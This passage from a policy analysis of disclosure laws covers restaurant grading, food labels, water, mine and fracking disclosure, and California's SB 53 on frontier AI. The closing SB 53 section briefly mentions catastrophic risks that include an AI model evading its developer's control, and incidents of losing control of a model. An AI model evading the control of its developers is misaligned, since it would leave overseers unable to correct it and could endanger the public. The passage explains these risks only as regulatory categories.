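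The finding became very influential. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) counts nearly 30 jurisdictions that adopted restaurant grading after the finding was published. Officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61 per cent of the policy debates the paper identified. Britain's Food Standards Agency was among those who cited it. *Full Disclosure* treats restaurant grades as a model for other disclosure laws, and all its evidence about the grades comes from Los Angeles.

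### A salmonella outbreak before the cards

Ho and colleagues discovered a problem with the Los Angeles finding while preparing a randomised trial of grading in Seattle and surrounding King County. They had planned to count hospital admissions, but the numbers varied so much by chance that even a 20 per cent fall would have been hard to detect. They then re-examined the Los Angeles finding to see why a fall had been so easy to detect there.

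They first reproduced the original result using data from the original years. Then they extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009 and collected the cases of food-borne illness that Californian doctors and laboratories must report to health departments. Reported cases provide much more data than admissions. In the late 1990s, Los Angeles averaged 213 hospital admissions a year for salmonella, compared with 1,701 laboratory-confirmed cases.

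The longer records showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before the grade cards were introduced. Cases peaked around 1994, just before Jin and Leslie's hospital data began in 1995. Northern California had no overall increase. The main source seems to have been a single large egg ranch. Egg producers responded with testing, vaccination and stricter safety procedures, and salmonella declined across Southern California, including in counties that did not change restaurant grading.

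Orange County, next to Los Angeles, did not grade restaurants at all. The table gives reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people.

| Year | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (cards begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Between 1994 and 1999 the rate fell by 53 per cent in Los Angeles and by 56 per cent in Orange County. A comparison over a short period can be misleading when an outbreak is ending. In 1998 alone the rate fell by 3.9 cases per 100,000 people in Los Angeles and by 8.3 in Orange County, so a simple difference-in-differences for that year would implausibly suggest that the cards caused an extra 4.4 cases per 100,000.

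### The same effect where nothing changed

Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test. They applied Jin and Leslie's model to the other counties of Southern California as if those counties had introduced cards in 1998, and put Los Angeles in the comparison group. The model still showed admissions falling by about 24 per cent for the imaginary compulsory cards and 27 per cent for the imaginary voluntary ones. With the same data, the estimates for the real cards in Los Angeles were 27 per cent for compulsory cards and 24 per cent for voluntary ones.

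The outbreak explains much of this, but the model also had a technical flaw. Jin and Leslie used two comparisons, one with other places and one with other digestive disorders. This design requires a separate trend for each type of illness in each place. Their model included separate trends for Los Angeles but assumed that both types followed a single trend everywhere else.

The effect of this assumption is clearest when the comparison is the rest of Southern California. The figures below are changes in log admissions after January 1998, so −0.19 means a fall of about 17 per cent.

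| | Los Angeles | Rest of Southern California |
|---|---|---|
| Food-related | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Other digestive disorders | +0.08 | +0.09 |

The correct calculation takes the difference between the two places for food-related illness, and subtracts the same difference for other disorders:

(−0.19 + 0.19) − (0.08 − 0.09) = +0.01

The cards therefore had practically no effect. But if both types of illness have to share a trend outside Los Angeles, the model replaces −0.19 and +0.09 with their average, −0.05:

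(−0.19 + 0.05) − (0.08 + 0.05) = −0.27

This would be a fall of about 24 per cent, and it comes entirely from the averaging.

When the comparison is with all of California, correcting the flaw shrinks the estimate for compulsory cards from −0.31 to −0.20, which is still statistically significant. But much of California had escaped the outbreak, so admissions there would be expected to fall less. Adding campylobacter, a very common cause of food poisoning that Jin and Leslie had left out, makes salmonella less dominant in the totals and reduces the estimate to −0.10, which could easily be due to chance.

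A 2005 follow-up by Simon, Jin, Leslie and several public health researchers reported a 13 per cent fall in admissions. In their online appendix, Ho and colleagues could get close to this figure only by dropping every quarter in which an area had fewer than three admissions. With all the data, the estimated fall was about 4 per cent and not statistically significant. They suspect the follow-up left out months with no admissions, because it reported 7,972 observations where the design should have produced 10,944. CityHealth's *A, B, or C?*, a page that urges local governments to adopt grading, cites a fall of 13.1 per cent in Los Angeles without mentioning the dispute.

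### Jin and Leslie's reply

Jin and Leslie (2019) replied under the same title, defending their original conclusion but narrowing it. They still found a pronounced fall in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but the fall was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the cards may have had benefits outside the county, since a restaurant chain, for example, might have raised standards in every branch in the region.

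If they are right, the placebo test is misleading, because the other counties were also receiving some of the treatment. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, gave several reasons to prefer the outbreak as an explanation:

- Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles, and San Diego is about 120 miles from Los Angeles. Few people there would have been eating in restaurants with Los Angeles cards.
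- Salmonella had been falling across the region since 1994, more than three years before the cards.
- Any effect of the cards should have appeared first and most strongly in Los Angeles. Instead, the model gives an effect of the same size across Southern California in the first quarter of 1998.
- Pathogens other than salmonella showed no unusual fall in Los Angeles around 1998 where earlier trends were comparable.

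By Jin and Leslie's own figures, restaurants spent about 85 per cent of their days in the first quarter of 1998 without a grade card, because inspectors had not yet visited. It is hard to see how so few cards could have protected diners as far away as San Diego.

Handan-Nader and Ho also added 1993 and 1994 to the data in the reply. With these years included, Los Angeles was on a different trend from northern California well before the cards, so northern California is a poor guide to what would have happened in Los Angeles without them.

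Jin and Leslie now accept that their assumption about shared trends may have been wrong and that the corrected model's results are more trustworthy. Both sides agree that admissions in Los Angeles and the rest of Southern California moved together. They still disagree about why, but the egg outbreak is the much better explanation.

The cards may still have affected health. In the corrected comparison with Southern California from 1993 to 2009, the estimate for compulsory cards is +0.03 with a standard error of 0.09, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of about 14 per cent to a rise of about 23 per cent. The Los Angeles data are therefore compatible with a worthwhile benefit but are not good evidence of one.

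### Do higher scores mean cleaner kitchens?

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and sales, and say they have no evidence against them. The sales figures are fairly convincing. The scores are harder to interpret because inspectors knew that a low score would drive customers away.

Jin and Leslie found clear signs that the grade cards affected inspectors. Before the cards, the distribution of scores was smooth. Afterwards it had a large spike at exactly 90, the lowest score that earned an A, and a much smaller one at 80. They think it more likely that inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was just short of an A than that owners cleaned just enough to reach 90. For instance, a kitchen with two temperature violations and a dirty toilet should score 88, but an inspector who ignores the toilet can give it 90.

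Leniency just below the cut-off cannot explain much of the 4.4-point rise. If inspectors gave 2 extra points to a tenth of restaurants, the average would increase by only 0.2. Inspectors scoring all restaurants more leniently could explain much more, and this would not produce a spike at the cut-off. They had already shown that they could change their standards quickly. Scores dropped right after the television report in November 1997, probably because inspectors became stricter, since kitchens are unlikely to have become dirtier that week.

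Other reforms may also have made kitchens cleaner. The rule that created the cards also required restaurant managers to get a food-safety certificate. The health department began closing restaurants at three times the usual rate, hired dozens of new inspectors, and adopted a policy of shutting any restaurant with critical violations on successive routine inspections. Owners who improved their kitchens in 1998 may have done so to earn an A or to avoid closure.

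The comparison between compulsory and voluntary display does not settle the matter either. Jin and Leslie treated the dates when cities made display compulsory as more or less random because they were unrelated to the characteristics of local restaurants, but Ho and colleagues found that they were related to the characteristics of the cities. Cities that adopted the rule in 1998 were generally larger and poorer than those that never did, with a median household income of about $43,000 compared with $83,000. Restaurants in the larger cities may have faced more competition, and so had more reason to clean up after the television report even without a card.

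Owners probably made some real improvements, because $13,000 a year is a strong incentive to keep food at the right temperature. But nobody has separated the cards' effect on kitchens from the effects of lenient scoring and tougher enforcement.

Different inspectors may also give the same kitchen different scores, and a kitchen's condition can change from day to day. Public health specialists had worried about both problems long before Los Angeles adopted its cards. The US Food and Drug Administration included restaurant grading in its model food code for decades but dropped it in 1976 because it doubted that grades were useful. Studies of whether restaurants with low scores cause more outbreaks have had mixed results.

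A letter grade can turn a small disagreement between inspectors into a large difference for the restaurant. Suppose a kitchen deserves a 93 and needs a 90 for an A, but its scores from single visits follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. It will miss the A it deserves about 27 per cent of the time, and lose sales as a result. Averaging four independent visits would cut that risk to about 12 per cent. But averaging would not help if the same strict inspector made all four visits, so a health department would also have to rotate its inspectors or train them to apply the same standard.

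### New York's grades

New York City introduced letter grades in 2010 and allocated $3.2 million to the scheme, increasing its food safety programme's budget by roughly 19 per cent. Ho's *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), as summarised by Ho and colleagues, concludes that inspectors differed too much for the grades to be reliable and that grading distorted how the city used its enforcement resources.

Grading can take up a lot of inspectors' time. A restaurant with a B has a strong reason to ask for another visit, even if its faults are unlikely to make anyone ill. If a department can make 40,000 visits a year, and a quarter of its 20,000 restaurants get an extra visit to settle their grade, only 35,000 visits are left for ordinary inspections. Some kitchens with serious hazards will then wait longer for an inspector, unless the city pays for more staff.

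Firestone and Hedberg (2018) reached a more favourable conclusion about health in *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections*. They found that after grading began, salmonella infections in New York City fell by 5.3 per cent a year relative to the rest of the state. Over four years, that would be a relative fall of about 20 per cent, as large as the one originally claimed for Los Angeles.

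Counting infections is better than counting hospital admissions because there are many more infections. But comparing the city with the rest of the state has the same potential weakness as comparing Los Angeles with the rest of California. New York City may buy its food from different suppliers than the towns upstate, so a contaminated product or a safety reform at one large supplier could affect the city more. The study also relies on salmonella, the illness that misled researchers in Los Angeles.

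The New York figure is encouraging but weak evidence that grades prevent illness, because researchers have not yet shown that it passes the tests the Los Angeles finding failed. Infections in New York and the comparison area should have followed similar paths for many years before 2010. Nearby places that shared the city's food supply but had no grades should show no comparable fall. Other illnesses that people catch in restaurants should also have declined.

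### The Seattle trial

The best test so far comes from Seattle and King County, where Ho and colleagues designed a grading system for the county and introduced it as a stepped-wedge trial. In this kind of trial, every area eventually gets the new policy at a randomly chosen time, and the areas still waiting serve as the comparison group. An outbreak could still affect the numbers, but it would not systematically end just as grading arrived.

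The researchers counted illnesses instead of hospital admissions. They planned the trial to have an 85 per cent chance of detecting a 20 per cent fall, the size of the effect originally reported for Los Angeles. Handan-Nader and Ho report that the trial produced no evidence that grading improved health.

The trial makes a 20 per cent benefit unlikely, at least in King County, but it could easily have missed a 5 per cent benefit. The county's kitchens may also have been cleaner before grading than those in Los Angeles were in 1997, which would have left less for grades to improve.

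## Where else has disclosure changed producers, and where has it failed?

Besides studying trans fat labels and restaurant grades, researchers have compared how consumers and producers respond to a wide range of food labels. They have also studied disclosure by water utilities, mines and gas drillers, where the people at risk are often not customers who can shop elsewhere.

### Food labels in general

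Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors*, pooled 60 studies from 11 countries. The labels included nutrition panels on packets, calorie counts on menus and placards on supermarket shelves. The researchers looked separately at what people ate or bought and at what manufacturers put in their products. These are the effects that were statistically significant:

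| Response | Change | 95% confidence interval | Results pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers: calories | −6.6% | −8.8 to −4.4 | 31 |
| Consumers: total fat | −10.6% | −17.7 to −3.5 | 13 |
| Consumers: other unhealthy options | −13.0% | −25.7 to −0.2 | 16 |
| Consumers: vegetables | +13.5% | +2.4 to +24.6 | 5 |
| Producers: sodium | −8.9% | −17.3 to −0.6 | 4 |
| Producers: artificial trans fat | −64.3% | −91.1 to −37.5 | 3 |

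These figures do not show that producers generally respond more than consumers. Labels reduced the calories and fat people consumed, but had no significant effect on the calories or fat in products. Manufacturers used less sodium, but World Obesity's research summary, *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors*, notes that people's sodium intake did not change significantly. Few studies measured recipes, so the research could have missed modest changes in sugar or saturated fat.

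Trans fat stands out partly because it is easy to replace. In Tufts Now's *Front and center* (2018), Dariush Mozaffarian, the senior author, notes that trans fat and sodium are both additives, which manufacturers may find easier to change than the fat or calories naturally in the ingredients. A baker can switch oils and sell much the same cookie, but cutting its calories by a third would mean making it smaller or noticeably different.

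This does not explain why trans fat fell seven times as much as sodium. One likely reason is that customers can taste salt, so a food maker that removes most of it may lose them. Another is that the trans fat figure may include the effects of lawsuits, bans and better frying oils. Many of the pooled studies were not randomised, and simply comparing recipes before and after a national label cannot separate the label's effect from that of other changes in the same period. The trans fat estimate also rests on only three results, so the true effect could be far from 64 per cent.

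Menu calorie counts seem to have had less effect on producers. Some fast-food chains added salads but did not lower their average calories. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016), an advocacy group, describes the evidence on customers as mixed, although several studies found that people ordered fewer calories in coffee shops, cafeterias and full-service chains. Restaurant studies often measure a single meal, and someone who orders a lighter lunch may eat a bigger dinner.

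### Chile's warning labels

In June 2016 Chile became the first country to require warnings on the front of all processed foods that exceeded set limits. Solid foods with more than 22.5 g of sugar per 100 g had to carry a sign reading "High in sugar", and those with more than 350 calories per 100 g needed a similar sign for calories. Chile also set limits for sodium and saturated fat.

In *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023) studied the law's effect on breakfast cereal, using the purchases of 524,000 regular Walmart customers and the nutrition panels of 94 cereals from before and after the law. Sales of labelled cereals fell by 26 per cent relative to unlabelled ones. Shoppers reacted most when the warning surprised them. Cereals they had wrongly believed to be low in calories lost about 40 per cent of their sales and did not recover, while those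 already thought to be high in calories recovered within about six months.

Manufacturers changed their recipes too. Of the 27 cereals above the sugar limit, 9 dropped below it, 6 of them to between 20 g and 22.5 g. Of the 55 above the calorie limit, 13 dropped below it, 8 of them to just under it. American food makers had similarly clustered just under 0.5 g of trans fat, the level below which the amount rounds to zero.

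The cereal study gives figures close to the consumer and producer parts of the exposure identity.

| What changes | Sugar | Calories |
|---|---|---|
| Shoppers switch, recipes stay the same | −6.8% | −0.6% |
| Recipes change, each cereal keeps its share of sales | −11.5% | −2.8% |

The producer part is larger for both, but the two rows come from different methods. Barahona and colleagues simulated the switching with an economic model and calculated the recipe change from the nutrition panels. Adding the rows would also leave out the cross term.

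In the model, the benefit to consumers from switching cereals alone was equivalent to 1.1 per cent of what they spent on cereal. Letting manufacturers change their prices and recipes as well made the benefit 70 per cent larger, even though reformulating a cereal raised its production cost by about 4 per cent of the average price. Nearly all the extra health benefit came from fewer calories. Removing sugar added little because a cereal just under the sugar limit carries no warning, so it looks as healthy as one with hardly any sugar.

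A regulator who expects producers to respond should set a different limit from one who thinks only about shoppers. Barahona and colleagues calculate that a sugar limit of 16.5 g per 100 g would give shoppers the most useful information if recipes never changed. If manufacturers can reformulate, the best limit is 8.5 g, and consumers gain 20 per cent more than they would at 16.5 g.

Cereal may not be typical of other foods. In *Food Labeling Policies*, Barahona, Otero and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis to the rest of the supermarket and found that customers bought 9 per cent less sugar and 6 per cent fewer calories per dollar spent. People switched from one cereal to another but hardly ever from cereal to eggs. Manufacturers reformulated nearly every yogurt that had been over the limit, but only 5 per cent of the cookies with warnings. Yogurt makers can replace sugar with a cheap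 sweetener, but cookies also need sugar for bulk and may crumble without it.

Producers sometimes reformulated even where shoppers had learned little. Most people already knew which soft drinks were sugary, so the warnings had a fairly small effect on sales. Yet Coca-Cola reformulated regular Fanta and Sprite in 2017, and both lost their sugar warnings. The share of savoury spreads, cheeses, ready meals, soups and sausages with enough sodium to need a warning also fell, from 74 to 27 per cent in a year, according to *Estimating Canadian sodium intakes and the health impact*.

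The whole country got the warnings at once, so researchers had no unaffected group of foods to compare with the labelled ones. The law also banned companies from selling labelled foods in schools or advertising them to children under 14. A cereal maker might therefore have cut sugar to keep its advertising, even if it expected shoppers to ignore the warning.

### Water customers who cannot switch

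Most households cannot switch water suppliers. In 1996 Congress nevertheless required community water suppliers to give customers an annual report on the contaminants in their water and any breach of the drinking water rules.

Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, studied 517 Massachusetts water systems from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that the larger utilities, which had to mail water-quality reports directly to customers, reduced their violations by 30 to 44 per cent. The Transparency Policy Project puts the fall in severe health violations at 40 to 57 per cent, but adds that Congress's audit agency was less optimistic about the reports in 2011.

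*Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2023) extended the research to the whole country. It found that violations fell nationally too, and found no evidence that utilities had achieved this by neglecting standards that customers were less likely to notice.

They also found no evidence that utilities' responses varied with their customers' demographics or politics. If public complaints had driven the improvement, utilities should have improved most where residents were well placed to complain, as factories did in areas with high voter turnout. A similar response everywhere fits better with managers not wanting to announce a violation to every household they served. But the differences between places may have been too small to detect.

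Water utilities already faced enforceable legal limits on contaminants, and the report added publicity. Utilities also take many of the samples themselves, so a fall in recorded violations doesn't prove that the water became cleaner to the same degree.

### Press releases and mine safety records

In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, began issuing press releases about employers it had fined heavily. The releases covered fines of at least $40,000 and went to local media and trade publications, according to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*.

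The $40,000 cut-off created a natural experiment. An employer fined $41,000 has probably behaved much like one fined $39,000, but OSHA issues a press release only about the first. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cut-off to study other workplaces and found that after a press release they complied much better with safety rules and had fewer worker injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did.

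Publicity cannot replace inspections, because OSHA can publicise only the violations that its inspectors find. Unlike most targeted transparency policies, this one has the government publish the facts and name only the worst offenders, so employers with good records get no credit for them.

Customers seem to have played little part. Johnson found evidence that employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from their workers, such as demands for higher pay for dangerous work. The American Economic Association warns in its summary of the research that press releases may become less effective as unions and local newspapers decline.

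The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a law mainly about banking, made some American mine owners include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. It applied to owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. The records were already public, so the rule isolates the effect of giving known information to a new audience. Christensen, Liu and colleagues (2016) compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners did not have to file such reports.

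The researchers studied 151 registered owners. Woody reports in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* that, relative to other mines, theirs received about 11 per cent fewer citations per hour of inspection and injuries fell by 13 per cent. The mines also became less productive. This suggests that owners changed how they ran their mines, since better record-keeping alone would not have made them less productive.

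Investors are the most likely source of the pressure. An early version of the research, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, reports that companies lost an average of 0.39 per cent of their value when they disclosed an imminent danger order, which requires a mine to withdraw workers from a dangerous area. But some of that loss may reflect the expected cost of interrupted production, which investors would have cared about however they learned of the order.

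The comparison is less secure because an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in 2010, three months before Congress passed the law. All mine owners then had reason to pay more attention to safety, but large listed companies may have reacted more strongly than small private ones even without the new reports.

### Fracking

Fracking forces fluid into rock at high pressure to release oil and gas, and it produces large amounts of toxic, salty wastewater. Federal law regulates fracking only lightly, but from about 2010, many states required companies to publish the location and operator of each new well and the chemicals in its fracking fluid.

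Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2025), in *Internalizing Externalities*, combined data on 154,324 wells in 16 states with 325,351 water-quality measurements taken between 2006 and 2019. They compared watersheds (areas that drain to a single outlet) with fracking to nearby ones without it, before and after each state's disclosure rule. Because the states acted at different times, a single national event, such as a drop in the oil price, would be unlikely to produce changes that coincided with each state's rule.

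Concentrations of salts typical of fracking wastewater fell by 9 to 14 per cent after the disclosure rules took effect. The falls were statistically significant for chloride, barium and strontium but generally not for bromide. Other measures of water quality did not improve in the same way, and the salts did not fall significantly in watersheds with only conventional wells, which the rules did not cover. Both comparisons are useful placebo tests, and the original Los Angeles result on food poisoning failed a similar one.

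The timing also points to fracking. Nearby water normally becomes saltier three to six months after drilling begins, when wastewater comes to the surface. This spike was 22 per cent smaller after the rules took effect. Companies drilled slightly fewer wells and still got as much from each one, but spills and leaks became less likely, so most of the improvement came from handling wastewater more carefully.

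This is stronger evidence of a real improvement than most research on the Toxics Release Inventory. The companies did not supply the water measurements, so they could not have created the fall by changing what they reported. The data also start several years before the rules, unlike the Inventory's.

Much of the pressure seems to have come from local campaigners and journalists. After the rules took effect, newspapers ran more stories about fracking's effects on the local environment, and anti-fracking groups gained volunteers and held more protests. Water quality improved more in counties that had a local newspaper or environmental group, and in those with more protests and critical coverage. These counties may have differed in other ways, such as having stricter local officials, so this comparison is less convincing than the overall fall in salt.

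Water quality also improved more where listed companies owned more of the wells. Bonetti and colleagues suggest that these companies face more scrutiny than private ones. But among factories reporting toxic releases, privately owned plants improved faster. Local scrutiny may matter more than whether a company is listed.

Residents could see who operated each well, but several operators might be working in the same watershed, so it was hard to tell which one had polluted a stream. The companies disclosed the chemicals they pumped into the ground, and they also became more careful with the wastewater that came out, though they had not been told to publish how they handled it. Unlike food makers, who could aim for a zero on the label, drillers had no single number that would satisfy their critics.

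### Surgeons who avoided sick patients

In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass operations, including rates for individual surgeons. Patients could in principle choose a safer surgeon, and surgeons with poor results would have a reason to improve.

In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), David Dranove and colleagues compared elderly heart patients in those two states with similar patients elsewhere. They found that surgeons and hospitals had begun to operate on healthier patients. They also found that the report cards helped match patients with suitable hospitals but, at least in the short run, led overall to more expensive care and worse health, particularly for the sickest patients.

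To see why a surgeon might respond this way, suppose she has 100 patients. Surgery carries a 1 per cent risk of death for 90 of them and a 15 per cent risk for the other 10. If she operates on everyone, her expected death rate is 2.4 per cent. If she turns away the 10 sickest, it falls to 1 per cent without any improvement in her work. But if a quarter of those 10 then die for lack of surgery, expected deaths among the original 100 patients rise from 2.4 to 3.4.

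Both states adjusted their figures for how ill the patients were, which should remove the incentive to refuse sicker ones. But a surgeon who examines a patient may notice risks that the adjustment misses, and could still improve their own results by refusing that patient. A biscuit maker can't improve its results by turning away customers, because those results don't depend on its customers' health.

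### Warnings everywhere

California's voters approved Proposition 65 in 1986. It requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to any of about 900 chemicals that the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. A business can omit the warning if the exposure is small enough, but must be able to prove this in court. Private citizens can sue over a missing warning and keep part of the penalty.

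Putting up a sign is much cheaper than testing every product or fighting a lawsuit, so businesses often post one as a precaution. Californians see the warnings in car parks, hotels and cafés. Most signs give no amounts, so a reader can't tell a serious hazard from a trivial one or work out which of two cafés is safer. And when nearly every business has a sign, each gains little by removing the chemical.

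Some manufacturers have changed their products anyway. In 2008 several potato chip makers, including Frito-Lay, settled a Proposition 65 lawsuit by California's attorney general by agreeing to reduce acrylamide, a probable carcinogen that forms when starchy food is fried. A national brand has more to lose from a cancer warning than a car park does. But the lawsuit put more direct pressure on the companies than shoppers did. Proposition 65 is also closer to a general warning than to targeted transparency.

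### Minerals from a war zone

The Dodd-Frank Act also requires listed companies to investigate whether the tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold in their products came from the Democratic Republic of Congo or a neighbouring country. Armed groups in eastern Congo had been making money from mines, and Congress hoped publicity would cut off their income.

Chicago Booth Review's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* discusses this rule and the one on mine safety, and suggests that the approach is working. But the research it describes concerns American mines, where the company that files the report also controls the hazard. Electronics companies are separated from Congolese mines by traders and smelters that combine ore from many places, and many companies have reported that they could not determine where their minerals came from.

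A company can produce a clean report by buying its minerals from another part of the world. Some buyers avoided the region after Congress passed the law, which threatened the income of miners who had nothing to do with armed groups. The company improves its own record without solving the problem, as a surgeon does by turning away a risky patient. The success of the mine safety rule is therefore weak evidence that the minerals rule reduced violence in Congo.

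### Six conditions

The following conditions could plausibly help a disclosure law change what producers do:

- **Countable harm.** The published figure measures the hazard, or something close to it.
- **A firm to blame.** Outsiders can connect the harm to a particular firm.
- **An affordable fix.** The firm can reduce the harm at a reasonable cost.
- **An audience with leverage.** Somebody who sees the figure can make life harder for the firm.
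- **Outside checking.** Somebody other than the firm produces the figure or can readily test it.
- **A threat of regulation.** The firm already faces penalties over the hazard or has reason to expect stricter rules.

The ratings below are rough judgments, and specialists could reasonably dispute many of them.

| Case | Countable harm | Firm to blame | Affordable fix | Audience with leverage | Outside checking | Threat of regulation | Result |
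|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic releases | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Little | Yes | Probably some reduction, but regulation did more |
| Trans fat labels | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Widespread reformulation, with several causes |
| Restaurant grades | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Higher scores, but no good evidence of less illness |
| Chile's food warnings | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Sugar in cereal down 11.5% |
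| Menu calorie counts | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Partly | Partly | Little | Mixed effects on customers, little change in recipes |
| Drinking-water reports | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Violations down 30–44% in Massachusetts |
| Workplace press releases | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | One release worth 210 inspections |
| Mine safety records | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Injuries down 13%, lower productivity |
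| Fracking | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Salt in nearby water down 9–14% |
| Heart-surgeon report cards | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Partly | Yes | Little | Surgeons avoided sick patients |
| Proposition 65 | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Little | Yes | Warnings everywhere, some reformulation |
| Conflict minerals | No | Partly | Rarely | Partly | Little | Partly | Origins often unknown, some buyers left the region |

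In six of the cases, producers clearly improved and researchers have linked at least part of the improvement to disclosure: trans fat, Chile's warnings, drinking water, workplace press releases, mine safety and fracking. In all six, at least some firms could afford to reduce the harm. Where producers rarely could, as with menus, heart surgery and conflict minerals, they changed little or made themselves look better without improving.

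Firms in all six successful cases also faced a threat of regulation. The threat does not guarantee success, since factories reporting toxic releases and businesses covered by Proposition 65 faced it too. But because it was present in every successful case, we can learn little from these cases about what disclosure would achieve on its own.

The other conditions seem to matter less. Drillers became more careful even though residents could rarely trace pollution to one company. In heart surgery, the harm could be counted, the surgeon could be identified and the state compiled the figures, yet the sickest patients still ended up worse off.

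This evidence is a weak basis for a general rule. Researchers tend to choose laws with good data, and a study that finds a clear effect is easier to publish than one that finds nothing. Knowing how a law turned out can also influence its ratings, as it can with Fung and colleagues' scores for embeddedness.

Twelve cases are also too few to separate the effects of six conditions. Even if each condition is either present or absent, there are 64 possible combinations, and twelve cases can cover at most twelve. A condition can easily appear in every success by chance. Suppose that none of the conditions makes any difference and that each is independently present in three-quarters of disclosure laws. The probability that a particular condition appears in all six successes is 0.75⁶, or about 18 per cent, and the probability that at least one of the six does is about 69 per cent.

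A fairer test would rate a large group of laws, including obscure ones, before anyone knew their results.

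## What must frontier AI developers disclose, and to whom?

In September 2025 California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which makes developers of the most powerful AI models publish how they guard against catastrophe. Unlike factory smoke, trans fat and dirty kitchens, which harm people every day, the disasters it covers have not yet happened. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025, and Illinois's governor signed one in July 2026. As of December 2026, only California's is in force.

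### Who has to disclose

*California SB 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, which it defines as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data, like those behind chatbots) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would take about 116 days to do that many. Later training counts towards the total. If a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and refines it with another 3 × 10²⁵, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is over the threshold.

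Most of the duties fall only on large frontier developers, which, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with revenue of $400 million still has to publish a basic report on each new frontier model and notify the state of serious incidents. But if it failed to do either, the attorney general could not seek the law's civil penalties, which apply only to large developers.

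The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. The definition also leaves out harms that add up slowly, such as bad medical advice given to many people one at a time.

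### What the public can read

A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what it does then, how it uses outside experts, and how it prevents theft of the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves). The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

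Each developer writes its own danger thresholds and safeguards, and the law then requires it to comply with them. A developer that fails to test a new model for knowledge of bioweapons has broken the law only if it had promised to run that test.

Developers must also publish a transparency report whenever they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. They can include it in a system card or model card, the longer technical documents that AI companies often publish about their models. The law lists seven items for every frontier developer and four more for large ones. The table shows what these items might look like for an invented model called Heron, whose developer does little more than the law requires.

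| Required item | Heron's entry | Can readers compare it with other models? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's website | A web address | Nothing to compare |
| Way to contact the developer | An email address | Nothing to compare |
| Release date | 3 March 2026 | Yes |
| Languages | 40 languages, listed by name | Yes |
| Types of output | Text and images | Yes |
| Intended uses | General assistance, research and programming | No, prose |
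| Restrictions on use | No help with weapons or crime | No, prose |
| Assessments of catastrophic risk | Tests of biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks | No, prose |
| Results of those assessments | 61% on an in-house virology test, below the developer's threshold of 70% | A number, but from the developer's own test |
| Involvement of outside evaluators | One laboratory tested the model for five days | Partly |
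| Other steps taken under the framework | A safety committee approved the release | No, prose |

Readers can directly compare only three of the eleven items, and none of those three concerns danger. Heron's virology score comes closest to measuring a hazard, but SB 53 requires only a summary of the results, so the developer could have left the score out. If a rival reported 75 per cent on a different test, with a threshold of 80, readers could not tell which model is more capable in virology, let alone which is safer. The law standardises the report's headings but lets the developer decide most of the facts that go under them. It encourages developers to publish more than the minimum, but it prescribes no common test.

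Developers may also redact whatever they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

### What only officials see

A transparency report is due only when a developer makes a model available to others. A company could use a new model internally for months, for instance to write software, without publishing a report on it. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They do this every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule.

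The same office receives reports of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- Somebody accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury.
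- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
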